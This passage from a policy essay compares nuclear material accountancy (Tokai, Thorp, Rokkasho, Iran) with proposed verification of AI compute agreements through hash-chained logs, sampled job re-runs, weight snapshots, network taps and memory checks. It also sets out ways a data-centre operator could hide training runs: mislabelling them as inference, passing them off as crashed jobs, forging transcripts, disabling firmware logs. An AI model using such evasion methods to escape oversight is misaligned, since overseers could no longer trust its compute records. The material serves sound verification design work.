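Lyman doubts that the figures are as precise as they look, because plutonium in waste and metal tubing is hard to measure and the estimate for decay depends on the original mix of isotopes, which was also uncertain. The remaining 59 kg is about 0.8 per cent of the plutonium the plant processed. That is within the 1 per cent uncertainty that the IAEA expects of reprocessing plants, but it is also more than seven significant quantities. The agency's confidence must therefore have come largely from its other inspections and the waste samples.

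The published accounts were still hard to interpret a year later. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, from CNIC, the citizens' group Takagi had belonged to, found decreases of 4 kg at the reprocessing plant and 9 kg at the fuel plant. Both appeared under a heading that covered internal processes, including transfers to waste, so readers could not tell how much of the 13 kg was MUF. The operator explained the figures only after a member of parliament asked.

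### The leak at Thorp

The Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England dissolved used fuel in acid and weighed the liquid in two suspended tanks. The tanks vibrated, and after 11 years a feed pipe cracked where it entered one of them. Because the liquid escaped before staff had weighed it, the loss appeared as a shipper/receiver difference between the plutonium and uranium that customers had sent and what the plant recovered. The normal range was within 0.45 per cent either way. The plant processed fuel in batches called campaigns, and the leak affected three of them. Nuclear Engineering International summarised what the operator's board of inquiry found:

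| Date | Shipper/receiver difference | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | 0.59% for the first campaign | Did not regard it as significant |
| 17 March 2005 | 3% for the second campaign | Confirmed it with an independent check, but suspected an error in the calculation |
| 22 March 2005 | Still unusual for the first campaign, apparently normal for the third | Blamed a calculation error and sped up the final balances |
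| 13–14 April 2005 | 3.9% for the first campaign, 9% for the third | Told operations managers, who had known nothing of the concern |
| 19–20 April 2005 | | Stopped the plant and found the liquid with a camera |

About 83 cubic metres of liquid lay on the floor of a sealed steel-lined cell. Lyman gives its plutonium content as 190 kg, while Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, give 160 kg. Either figure is at least 20 significant quantities. None of the liquid left the cell, and the operator recovered it in May 2005. The company paid a £500,000 fine, and the plant did not get permission to restart until January 2007.

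The second campaign ended on 29 January, but its result was not available until 17 March because the calculations can take more than a month. Staff then spent another month trying to explain the result. According to the US Department of Energy bulletin *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), people at every level believed that a loss of that size was impossible in such a modern plant, so the paperwork had to be wrong.

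They had other evidence. A sample taken from the cell's sump in August 2004 contained 50 grams of uranium per litre, but a computer link was down and the result did not reach the people who could have acted on it. The gauge that measured the depth of liquid in the sump had a history of false readings. Its "low" alarm had been on 85 per cent of the time since 2000, and operators had stopped paying attention to the gauge.

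Both sides of the argument about accountancy can cite this case. The material balance revealed a loss that the leak detectors had missed, although Livens and Bodel point out that the accounts were not designed to monitor the plant. But Lyman found no sign that Euratom noticed the leak any sooner, even though it had access to the operator's data and ran its own statistical tests. If a thief had taken the same plutonium out of the building, the shipper/receiver differences would have been identical, and staff would probably still have spent a month checking their calculations.

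In 2002 Euratom found what it called an unacceptable amount of MUF at the Cadarache plant in France. About two years later it accepted the operator's explanation, which involved poorly described old material and differences between the two sides' measurements. Sellafield's accounts published in February 2005 showed 29.6 kg of plutonium as MUF, and the operator said nothing had left the site. In *Sellafield inspection ID 53950* (2026), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation still reported minor shortfalls in how the site checks its accounts and assesses such discrepancies.

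### What Rokkasho's designers changed

Engineers could plan safeguards for Japan's large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho before it was built, whereas at Tokai they had been adding them to a plant that was already running. The American laboratory PNNL (2010) describes a 1987 plan to improve safeguards at Tokai, which found that the IAEA did not understand the plant's operations well enough and that safeguards had not been a priority. The technical work at Tokai included measuring the volume of liquid in tanks more accurately, improving how samples were prepared for distant laboratories, and introducing solution monitoring, which tracks the liquid in the tanks so that inspectors can see unexpected changes.

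Near real time accountancy also came out of the work at Tokai. *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014) explains that standard accountancy could not give high confidence of timely detection at four large plutonium plants on one Japanese site, so the IAEA added frequent balances, starting with a fuel plant. *Evaluation and development plan of NRTA measurement methods* states that the method requires Rokkasho to close a balance every month. The IAEA and Japan have also jointly run a laboratory there since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, so samples do not have to wait for transport abroad.

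These changes shorten the kind of delay that occurred at Thorp, but they do not remove the measurement error. At Section 4's 8-tonne plant, monthly balances could reliably detect only losses of about 22 kg or more. Lyman, writing while engineers were testing Rokkasho, had seen no report claiming that safeguards there could meet the agency's detection goals. He also objected to the shared laboratory because an operator might tamper with samples. He noted that the system's own designers considered full cooperation by the state and the operator the most important factor in its success, but an inspector cannot count on cooperation from an operator who is stealing material.

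Nobody has tested the design in full commercial operation. The Japan Times' *Construction of Tohoku nuclear-fuel reprocessing plant ongoing after 30 years* (2025) reported that the company expected to finish the plant in fiscal 2026, more than 25 years late.

### Iran's missing inventory

The IAEA's dispute with Iran began over whether Iran's declarations were complete. Inspectors had found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, and on 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined the 12-day campaign.

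Before the attacks, inspectors were at Iranian plants almost every day. Iran has since kept them out of the bombed sites. The IAEA's books showed 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and 8,599.6 kg at lower enrichments, according to the agency's latest report, as cited in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The 60 per cent material contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency has a book inventory but no physical inventory, so nobody can calculate MUF, and the amount missing could be anything from zero to the whole stock.

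The agency followed most of the steps in its procedure, with little effect:

- In November 2025 it reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge, meaning its unbroken record of where the material was. As Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* explains, Iran's agreement obliges it to send a special report after an event such as an attack, and the agency called that report indispensable.
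- Before the Board's meeting in June 2026 it described verification as "long overdue", according to The Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?*
- In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years.
- On 13 November 2026 it reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) quotes.

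The November report came 17 months after the bombing began, whereas the old timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium was one month. The agency still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in March that a significant amount of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. That would be a benign answer for accountancy, but inspectors have to see the material to confirm it.

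Iran argues that it cannot accept normal inspections while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. When the US State Department offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, Iran said the offer could draw inspectors into spying. An AI company or a government might make the same complaint about auditors who see inside its data centres.

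### Why innocent causes give a cheat cover

Plants that handle powder and acid can lose track of material in many ordinary ways, and theft is rare, so an investigator who expects a mistake will usually be right. But that expectation also protects anyone who does steal. At Tokai in 1994, an instrument with 15 per cent uncertainty measured about 43 kg of plutonium in three glove boxes. If an operator had taken 4 kg and cleaners had later recovered the other 39 kg, investigators would have blamed the instrument for the difference.

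Lyman criticizes the agency for leaving discrepancies unresolved for years because it was reluctant to treat them as violations. But inspectors who accused Japan in 1994 would almost certainly have been wrong, and a few wrong accusations could make other states less willing to cooperate. Inspectors therefore have to decide in advance how large a discrepancy to pursue, knowing that an operator who intends to cheat will plan around that threshold.

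### Alarm levels as a game

Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty treated this decision as a problem in game theory. In their inspection games, the inspector sets the alarm anticipating that the operator will know how it is set and then choose whether to cheat. The 3.3σ rule fixes the chances of error beforehand, regardless of what the operator wants.

A simple version needs four outcomes for the operator. Honest operation is worth 0, or −f if a false alarm leads to a costly investigation. Cheating is worth a gain of d if it goes unnoticed and −b if the inspector catches it. Let α be the false alarm rate and p the chance that cheating raises an alarm. Honesty is the better choice if

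−αf ≥ (1 − p)·d − p·b

which rearranges to

p ≥ (d + αf) / (d + b)

Take the theft of 2 kg of plutonium from the pellet area, where σMUF is 1.5 kg, and ignore the cost of false alarms, so that f = 0. The inspector can then set the alarm as follows:

| Penalty compared with the gain | Chance of an alarm needed | Alarm threshold | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2.0 kg | 9% |
| 4 times | 20% | 3.3 kg | 1.5% |
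| 9 times | 10% | 3.9 kg | 0.45% |

A severe penalty lets the inspector deter theft with far less than a 95 per cent chance of detection, and investigate fewer honest operators. But the calculation assumes that every alarm caused by a theft leads to the penalty. Suppose investigators recognise only one in four of the thefts that set off an alarm, and accept an innocent explanation for the rest. With a penalty of four times the gain, the chance of an alarm then has to be 80 per cent to deter theft. To achieve that, the inspector has to lower the alarm threshold to about 0.74 kg, which raises the false alarm rate to 31 per cent. The honest operator whose MUF was 0.8 kg would then face an investigation.

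If each false alarm stops production or exposes trade secrets, f is large and honesty becomes less attractive, so the inspector needs a higher chance of detection to compensate.

The operator can also choose when to steal. If it can spread a fixed total over a year in any pattern, the inspector's best test is to add up the year's balances with equal weight, because the operator could steal more in any month that counted for less. For the 8-tonne plant that loses 8 kg a month, this test would have about a 99 per cent chance of detecting the 96 kg loss if errors in different months were unrelated, but the result would come only at the end of the year.

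The weakness of these games is that they require values for d and b. Nobody can say what a first bomb is worth to a government, or whether the Security Council would impose a penalty. The corresponding values for a secret AI model are also unknown. Still, the formula shows that faster and more reliable investigations can substitute for better measurement.

### A hundred false alarms a year

Suppose an AI agreement covers 500 data centres and auditors close a balance for each one every quarter, or 2,000 balances a year. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, they would investigate about 100 false alarms a year, and nearly one data centre in five would have at least one. If each case took two years to settle, as at Cadarache, about 200 would be open at any time.

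Suppose also that two of the 2,000 balances conceal a diversion that the test has a 95 per cent chance of detecting. About 98 per cent of alarms would be false. A 1 per cent false alarm rate would produce 20 false alarms, still 92 per cent of the total. Investigators would soon learn to expect a software fault, as Thorp's staff expected a calculation error.

With daily balances, which the largest clusters need, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce more than 9,000 false alarms a year across 500 data centres. To bring the number back to 100, the auditor would have to raise the alarm threshold from 1.645σ to about 3.3σ.

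These figures assume that the gaps follow a bell curve, as measurement errors roughly do. Unexplained chip-time would come mostly from faults in equipment and record-keeping, and each of the common faults also offers a cheat an excuse:

| Innocent cause | What the account shows | Evidence an operator could offer | How a cheat could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training job crashes | Chips were busy but produced no result after the last checkpoint | The checkpoint, error messages and the restarted job | Report a hidden run as a failed one |
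| The logging system loses records | Chips were busy but no job is on file | Power readings and network records | Delete the log of a hidden run |
| A chip is faulty | The chip is present but does little or no work | A repair record and a test of the chip | Keep a working chip on the repair list |

Failed jobs alone could outweigh everything else. A training run on 50,000 chips that lost an hour's work to a crash every day would waste 4.5 million chip-hours in a quarter. That is more than twice the unexplained time in Section 3's data centre, and enough for about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed. An auditor who accepted all of that time as crash losses could miss a substantial hidden run.

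At Tokai, PNC could prove its explanation by opening the glove boxes, but a data centre's operator can offer only records made at the time and perhaps a repeat of the failed job. Cankaya calls this difficulty the attribution problem. An auditor can't tell from a mismatch alone whether it came from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or a misjudgement by the checking software. Deterrence weakens if a cheat knows that others will accept a malfunction as an excuse, but the agreement collapses if the auditor treats every fault as a violation.

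Cankaya's case for a workable system starts from a covert adversary, a party that wants to cheat only if it can stay hidden. Such a party is deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain, which is close to the condition in the inspection game. Repeated checks help because the party has to escape detection every time. With a 10 per cent chance of detection each quarter, it would get through three years undetected only about 28 per cent of the time. Repeated checks lose this advantage if inspectors accept a plausible excuse for each alarm.

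He recommends testing the system before use to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. He also recommends that the parties agree on a procedure in which the operator discloses more at each stage, until the investigation establishes either technical error or malice. He leaves the design of that procedure open and asks what experience with nuclear and other arms control could contribute.

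The nuclear cases suggest setting a time limit, which the investigations at Tokai lacked. If the operator could not support an explanation within, say, 30 days, the auditor would record the unexplained hours as undeclared work, whatever their cause. This would sometimes be unfair to an honest operator with poor logs, but it would give every operator a reason to keep good ones, and the auditor would not have to prove intent.

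An escalation rule could keep the workload manageable. Suppose one alarm leads only to questions and a check of the records, and a second within a year leads to an on-site inspection. If alarms at honest data centres are independent, about 1.4 per cent of them will have two or more in four quarters. That is seven of the 500 in a year, few enough for the auditor to investigate thoroughly. But a data centre with a persistent logging fault would keep triggering inspections, and an operator who used the whole cluster for three days would raise only one alarm. The rule would therefore also need to require an immediate inspection after any single gap large enough for a prohibited training run.

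## Checking past computation from sealed records

An auditor who investigates a gap in a data centre's account has only records to examine, because the chips have long since been used for other work. Nuclear inspectors sometimes have a similar problem. They cannot measure fuel inside a running reactor or a welded canister, so they rely on evidence that nobody has touched the material since they last measured it. An auditor of AI compute would always depend on similar evidence that nobody had altered the records, and would also need a way to test whether the records were true when they were made.

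### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

The IAEA uses containment and surveillance, such as walls, seals and cameras, to maintain continuity of knowledge about nuclear material. As long as nothing suggests that anyone has reached the material, the agency can rely on an earlier measurement instead of repeating it.

A seal joins the moving parts of a container, so that nobody can open it without breaking either the seal or the container. Simple seals work only once and have a number and distinctive markings, which make it hard to replace one unnoticed. Others have a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of optical fibre and logs every opening. Inspectors must also examine the container and how the seal is attached, because an intact seal proves little if someone has cut a hole in the back of the drum. Where material would be difficult to measure again, the agency normally uses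 two separate safeguards, so that the failure of one, such as a camera, does not leave a gap in the evidence.

A broken seal does not prove theft, since a worker may have hit it with a forklift. Inspectors settle the question by measuring the contents. They can therefore usually recover from a loss of continuity of knowledge, though it takes a lot of work. Even in Iran, if inspectors found the missing uranium, they could weigh it and test its enrichment.

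A few steps in a nuclear plant are irreversible, and the agency can check these in advance. Before an operator welds a canister of used fuel for long-term storage, an automated system compares the operator's declarations with readings from the agency's instruments. If they match, the system notifies the operator, who can then weld the canister.

### Losing a record of computation

Every computation is irreversible in this sense, so the auditor's instruments have to capture what the chips are doing and seal the record while the work is still running. The hash is the counterpart of a seal. To stop an operator from quietly dropping a record, the recorder can include the previous hash in each new one:

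hₜ = H(recordₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function. If the operator removes or alters one record, every later hash changes, including the latest one, which the auditor already holds. Cankaya suggests a more elaborate structure of this kind to protect hashes on their way to the inspector.

Suppose the recorder in the data centre with 100,000 H100 chips fails for six hours. The gap covers 600,000 chip-hours, or about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 per cent of peak speed, and inspectors cannot reweigh past computation as they can nuclear material. The operator could run the jobs again, which would take the whole cluster another six hours. That would confirm that the jobs give the results it reported, but not that the chips ran them during the gap, because the operator could have computed the results earlier or on other chips.

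Backup equipment reduces the risk. A recorder that is down 1 per cent of the time would miss 21.6 hours in a 90-day period, or about 2.2 million chip-hours, slightly more than all the unexplained time in Section 3. Two such recorders with unrelated faults would both be down at the same time for only about 13 minutes. They would need separate power supplies and software, because a shared fault would stop both.

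The operator stores the data behind the hashes. Deleting that data prevents later checks, as welding the canister does, so an agreement should allow deletion only after the auditor has finished checking the period. Storage could be a burden. Cankaya mentions a US government rule, withdrawn in May 2026, that required federal agencies at the highest level of logging to keep full captures of their network traffic for 72 hours. A data centre with quarterly audits would have to keep its data at least 30 times as long.

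### Comparing the operator's figures with the inspector's

A seal preserves a false record as well as a true one. To test whether a nuclear operator's figures are true, inspectors measure a sample of the items themselves. For each item they subtract their own result from the operator's declared quantity. They then project the differences onto the whole group of items, and the result is the D statistic. If they measure n of N similar items,

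D = N × (sum of the differences in the sample) / n

Section 2 described an operator who took 2 kg of plutonium and overstated the closing stock as 109.2 kg. Suppose that this stock is in 40 cans with a declared 2.73 kg each, and that the operator took 50 g from every can. Inspectors measure ten cans and find an average shortfall of 50 g, so D is 40 × 50 g = 2 kg. Measurement error could also produce a difference. If the random error in each comparison is 30 g, and a systematic error of 10 g affects all of them, then

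σD = √((40 × 30 / √10)² + (40 × 10)²) ≈ 550 g

The difference is about 3.6 standard deviations, far too large to be weighing error. Closing stock is subtracted in the balance, so adding D to the operator's MUF of 0.8 kg gives the inspectors' figure of 2.8 kg from Section 2.

An operator who took the whole 2 kg from one can would be harder to catch this way, because a sample of ten would include that can only a quarter of the time. Inspectors therefore run quick tests on many items to find any that are almost empty, and measure a few precisely to find small shortfalls.

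For AI compute, the counterpart of a can is a job record, in which the operator declares that certain chips ran a certain job with a certain result. The auditor tests a record by running the job again, in whole or in part. Suppose that the data centre's quarterly output of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP is divided into 10,000 equal records. The auditor re-runs 100 of them and finds that three describe work that never took place. Each record covers 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, so

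D = 10,000 × (3 × 3.1 × 10^22) / 100 = 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate rests on three records, so the true amount could plausibly lie anywhere between 2 × 10^24 and 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The auditor can open an investigation without knowing the amount, because measurement error does not explain a record of a job that never ran, the way a bad scale might explain a can of nuclear material that is 50 g short.

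### How many records to check

Let N be the number of records, r the number of false ones, and β the chance that the auditor is willing to accept of missing them all. The number of records to check is approximately

n = (1 − β^(1/r)) × (N − (r − 1)/2)

Suppose that the operator hides a training run of 10^25 FLOP behind false records of other work. The run is about 3.2 per cent of the data centre's output, so about 320 of the 10,000 records are false. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, β is 0.05:

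n = (1 − 0.05^(1/320)) × (10,000 − 159.5) ≈ 92

The IAEA's glossary has a simpler formula that omits the final correction and gives 94. The longer formula also gave the figure of 211 cans in Section 5.

The number of records the auditor must check depends mainly on the share that are false. If the operator divided the same work into a million records, 32,000 would be false and the auditor would have to check 93, only one more than with 10,000 records. But smaller records take much less compute to check. Re-running 92 of the 10,000 large records would take 100 H100s more than two years, while re-running 93 of the million small ones would take them about eight days.

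The auditor also has to prevent the operator from choosing the size of the records. If the operator could put the whole hidden run into a single false record, the auditor would have to check 9,500 of the 10,000 records for the same 95 per cent chance of finding it. The records should therefore cover equal amounts of work, or the auditor should sample each record with a probability proportional to its FLOP.

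The figure of 92 assumes that a check always detects a false record. The IAEA distinguishes the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of recognising it as defective. If a check detects a false record only half the time, the auditor needs about 185 checks. If it detects one only one time in ten, the auditor needs about 930.

With reliable checks, a modest sample can rule out quite small amounts of false work. Cankaya calculates the largest share of false records that would still be plausible, with 95 per cent confidence, if every check in a sample came out clean. For this data centre the shares correspond to the following:

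| Records checked, all correct | Largest plausible share of false records | Equivalent in the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 300 | 0.99% | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |

The best estimator in Section 4 could not reliably detect amounts below about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Sampling does much better because each check compares a job with its own declared result, so the auditor does not have to infer the number of operations from power readings.

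### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

Where do trustworthy records come from? Shavit would make them on the chip, using its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. His scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the operator's storage. If the moments were predictable, the operator could swap in innocent weights beforehand.
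2. The firmware calculates a hash of this snapshot. It stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
3. The inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering. This can happen in the data centre or at a neutral site.
4. For each snapshot the operator supplies the training transcript, with the data in order and the saved checkpoints.
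5. On a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, they re-run parts of the training to test whether the transcript really leads to the snapshot.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. He assumed one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, so a chip that works on a run for 30 days has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, and a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, he found:

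| Size of training run | Example | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | GPT-3 | 24,300 |
| 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP | PaLM | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Projected model with 280 billion weights | 771 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | Projected model with a trillion weights | 60 |

Larger runs are easier to detect because they leave snapshots on more chips. However, a snapshot from before a run passes the threshold doesn't prove that the run exceeded it, because the operator could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, and suggests setting the threshold at half the run size that matters.

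He also estimated the staff needed to look for runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

Re-running everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the inspector tests only some of the stretches between consecutive checkpoints. The length of the stretches matters, as the size of the job records did. Suppose that 1 per cent of a run's transcript is false, perhaps because the operator trained on prohibited data for part of the time. If the transcript has 1,000 stretches, ten are false, and the inspector has to re-run 258, about a quarter of the run, for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. With 100,000 stretches, 298 are enough, or 0.3 per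 cent of the run. But every stretch needs a saved checkpoint. For a model with a trillion weights, 1,000 checkpoints take up 2 petabytes and 100,000 take up 200 petabytes, or more if the operator also has to save the training algorithm's internal state. The operator and the inspector would have to agree on a compromise between storage and repeated computation.

The scheme's main weakness is that a developer could forge a transcript. Earlier researchers developed a similar test, called proof of learning, to help developers prove that they had trained a model, but others found ways to fool it. Shavit's problem is harder, because the forger knows the real transcript and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit proposes that developers generate a model's starting weights from a known random-number generator, so that they can't present a half-trained model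 as a fresh start. They would also commit to the settings and data before training, when nobody could know which weights the chip would later record. Committing to the data in advance doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training. Shavit left open the problem of finding a test that takes little compute and is provably hard to fool.

On-chip logging also requires trust in the chip. An owner with unlimited physical access can defeat its security features, although most such attacks leave damage an inspector could find. If the manufacturer helps the owner cheat, which a government could force it to do, the firmware may contain a way to switch off the log.

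### Network taps and a closed environment

Cankaya thinks rival states should not try to build complex chips that both of them trust. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can change how a chip works by altering the traces of other elements in its silicon, without adding any circuits. Such a change is almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

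His 2026 design therefore records information outside the AI chips, on the network cables. It starts with containment. The operator groups chips into units, for inference perhaps a few hundred chips each, and guards, cameras and sensors help to ensure that nothing enters or leaves a unit except through monitored cables. The recording then works as follows:

1. A glass splitter copies the light in the cable to a tap, a simple device with no software. The tap calculates hashes of the traffic without interpreting it.
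2. The hashes leave through a gateway that turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. Both sides can see the hashes and check that the other has not altered them.
3. The operator writes a manifest, a list of what each group of hashes represents, such as the answer to a particular request.

The inspector can later choose hashes at random and ask the operator to produce the traffic behind them. The operator takes it to a closed environment inside its own data centre, connected to the outside only by tightly controlled links. The environment contains three sets of computers with parts from different suppliers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each set checks the traffic against the hashes, re-runs the job and checks whether the job followed the rules. The environment releases a result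 only if all three sets agree, and the result can be as short as a list of the hashes they checked.

Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, and perhaps neither side fully trusts them. Cankaya proposes controlling each chip with a much simpler trusted computer, which passes on the job's inputs but withholds the declared output. The chip can't copy the declared output, so it has to do the calculation. The simple computer then compares the chip's result with the declared output.

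A challenge can fail in three ways. If the operator cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, the operator fails outright. If the re-run gives a different output, the declaration may be false or something may have malfunctioned, and the parties face the attribution problem from Section 7. If the three sets of computers disagree, no result leaves the environment and the parties investigate. Each such failure reveals one bit of information, so an inspector could cause them on purpose to learn more, and the parties would have to agree on a maximum number of failures.

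Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. He thinks most of it could be built from existing parts, which would let governments install it on chips already in use. But he presents the system as a draft for others to criticise, and some components do not exist yet. Training would also be harder to monitor than inference, because the parties would have to enclose a whole cluster or tap its much faster internal links.

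### Numerical differences between runs

Both designs depend on re-running a job and getting the declared result, but AI chips do not always give the same answer twice. They round numbers after each step, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In an AI model the order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator divides the model between chips, and the number of requests the chips process together. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer, which may change the rest of the text.

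One remedy is a tolerance. In the proof of learning that Shavit builds on, the inspector re-runs training from checkpoint i to checkpoint i + k and accepts the result if

‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

where W is the declared set of weights, W′ is the one from the re-run, and ε allows for normal numerical noise. Like an alarm threshold for MUF, a larger ε means fewer false alarms but gives a forger more room. Because there are so many checks, false alarms have to be very rare. If auditors checked 3,000 records a quarter in each of the 500 data centres in Section 7, and rejected one honest record in a thousand, they would have 6,000 false alarms a year. Keeping the total to 100 would mean rejecting no more than one honest record in 60,000.

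Inference can be checked statistically instead. *DiFR* (2025), one of the papers Cankaya builds on, describes a test in which the checker feeds the finished text through the model in one pass, which is quicker than generating it again word by word. The test allows for noise but can still detect that the operator used a cheaper version of the model with more coarsely rounded weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses operators who use the noise to smuggle out data in a model's answers. According to Cankaya, the paper lowered the maximum amount they could hide by orders of magnitude compared with earlier work.

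The other remedy is to eliminate the differences. Verde, a system from 2025, fixes the order of operations and uses 32-bit numbers, and gets identical results on several types of Nvidia chip. However, 32-bit arithmetic is slower than the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Cankaya's 2026 paper, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, describes a method that leaves the operator's arithmetic unchanged. The operator logs everything that affects rounding, and the checker imitates the original order of additions in software. Only the number of requests in each batch changes during normal inference, so the extra log is small. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the results of Qwen3 4B. This is encouraging, but that model has 4 billion weights, hundreds of times fewer than a trillion-weight model, and he has not yet optimised the software for speed. Exact re-runs of large training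 jobs remain a separate problem.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the closed environment. They let an operator show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. In one test, zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. A thousand such proofs would take about 223 chip-hours, which is little computing time for a data centre, although larger models would take longer. These proofs use whole numbers, so they do not reproduce a chip's rounding exactly. The effect on quality is small. One 7-billion-weight model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 7.036 to 7.049. But the output may still differ from the one the operator declared.

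### Why Cankaya wants evidence on every job

Cankaya argues against relying on FLOP totals and says the records should identify every forward pass, meaning every use of a model to process an input. A total is not enough to check the rules he gives as examples. Governments might require developers to register every checkpoint, get a model approved before using it even internally, or keep its written reasoning readable for humans. They might also ban certain uses.

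An agreement that only limited the size of training runs might need no more than compute totals, and inspectors would then have no reason to look at anyone's conversations with a chatbot. Shavit's weight snapshots are closer to this approach, and he suggests looking for less demanding, less detailed checks, with more demanding ones used only when something looked wrong. Cankaya asks his readers whether he is attempting too much.

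An operator could still mislabel work under the narrower agreement. In Section 3, an operator hid a run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP by declaring 12 million chip-hours of training as inference, and every total agreed. To find that run, the auditor has to pick individual inference jobs and test whether they took place. So Cankaya is right that totals are insufficient, even for a simple limit on training. The scope of the rules affects how much an inspector examines within each job. Under a limit on training, the closed environment could confirm that a job was inference without checking what the text was about.

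The cost of such detail depends mostly on storage. If each of 100,000 chips produces 1,000 tokens a second and the operator stores four bytes per token, the records take up about 35 terabytes a day, or 3 petabytes in 90 days, a modest amount for a data centre of this size. Cankaya's cost estimate allows for total traffic on the monitored cables of up to a hundred times what users' requests would produce, or about 300 petabytes over the same period. The estimate is uncertain because nobody has published measurements of what this traffic consists of.

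Confidentiality may be a harder obstacle. Computers built by a rival state would process the operator's weights and its customers' data inside the closed environment, and Cankaya says a leak of just a few bits could matter. A precedent from arms control is CIVET, a system American researchers built to examine radiation from nuclear warheads. It ran jointly developed software on simple hardware and gave inspectors only a yes or no answer. But CIVET answered one fixed kind of question, while an AI inspector would want to run new programs as the rules changed, and software that can do more is harder to secure. The environment might fill only three server racks, though, which guards can watch far more closely than a whole data centre.

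### Work that nobody logged

If an operator trains a forbidden model without recording it, an auditor could re-run every job in the archive and find them all correct. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with a drum that is missing from the inventory list, because a random sample from the list can never include it.

Auditors can partly solve this by drawing the sample from chip-time instead of from the records. The auditor picks a chip and a minute at random and asks the operator what that chip was doing. If a hidden run took up 3.2 per cent of all chip-time, 92 such questions would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. The operator would then have to produce a record that did not exist. It could claim that the chip was idle, but the server's power meter would show otherwise. It could also invent a job, but the auditor could test that by re-running the job and checking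 whether matching traffic had passed the tap at that time.

Taps cannot record work that stays inside a closed unit, so Cankaya adds checks on the chips' memory. The inspector fills all of a unit's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the operator has kept a hidden model there, some of the random data will not fit. The operator could fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, but this takes longer. A server reads its own main memory in roughly 100 nanoseconds, while getting data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that an inspector can measure this difference over a data centre's network. Filling a unit's main memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. This check is the closest of these proposals to a physical inventory, but it covers only what is in memory that day and provides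 no evidence about earlier work.

Hidden work is also useless to the operator if its results cannot get out. Cankaya considers it realistic to limit secret channels, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power lines, to less than a few kilobits per second. This limit protects against the theft or transfer of a hidden model much better than against its use. At one kilobit per second, copying out a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take about 500 years, but the same channel could carry about 20 words of text a second, so an operator could leave the model inside the unit and read its answers.

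Other work does not appear in any record, including jobs on the chips that Shavit would exempt and anything that ran before the recorders were installed. An unregistered cluster has no taps, and its chips are not on the list from which the auditor samples.

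## Counting chips and looking for undeclared ones

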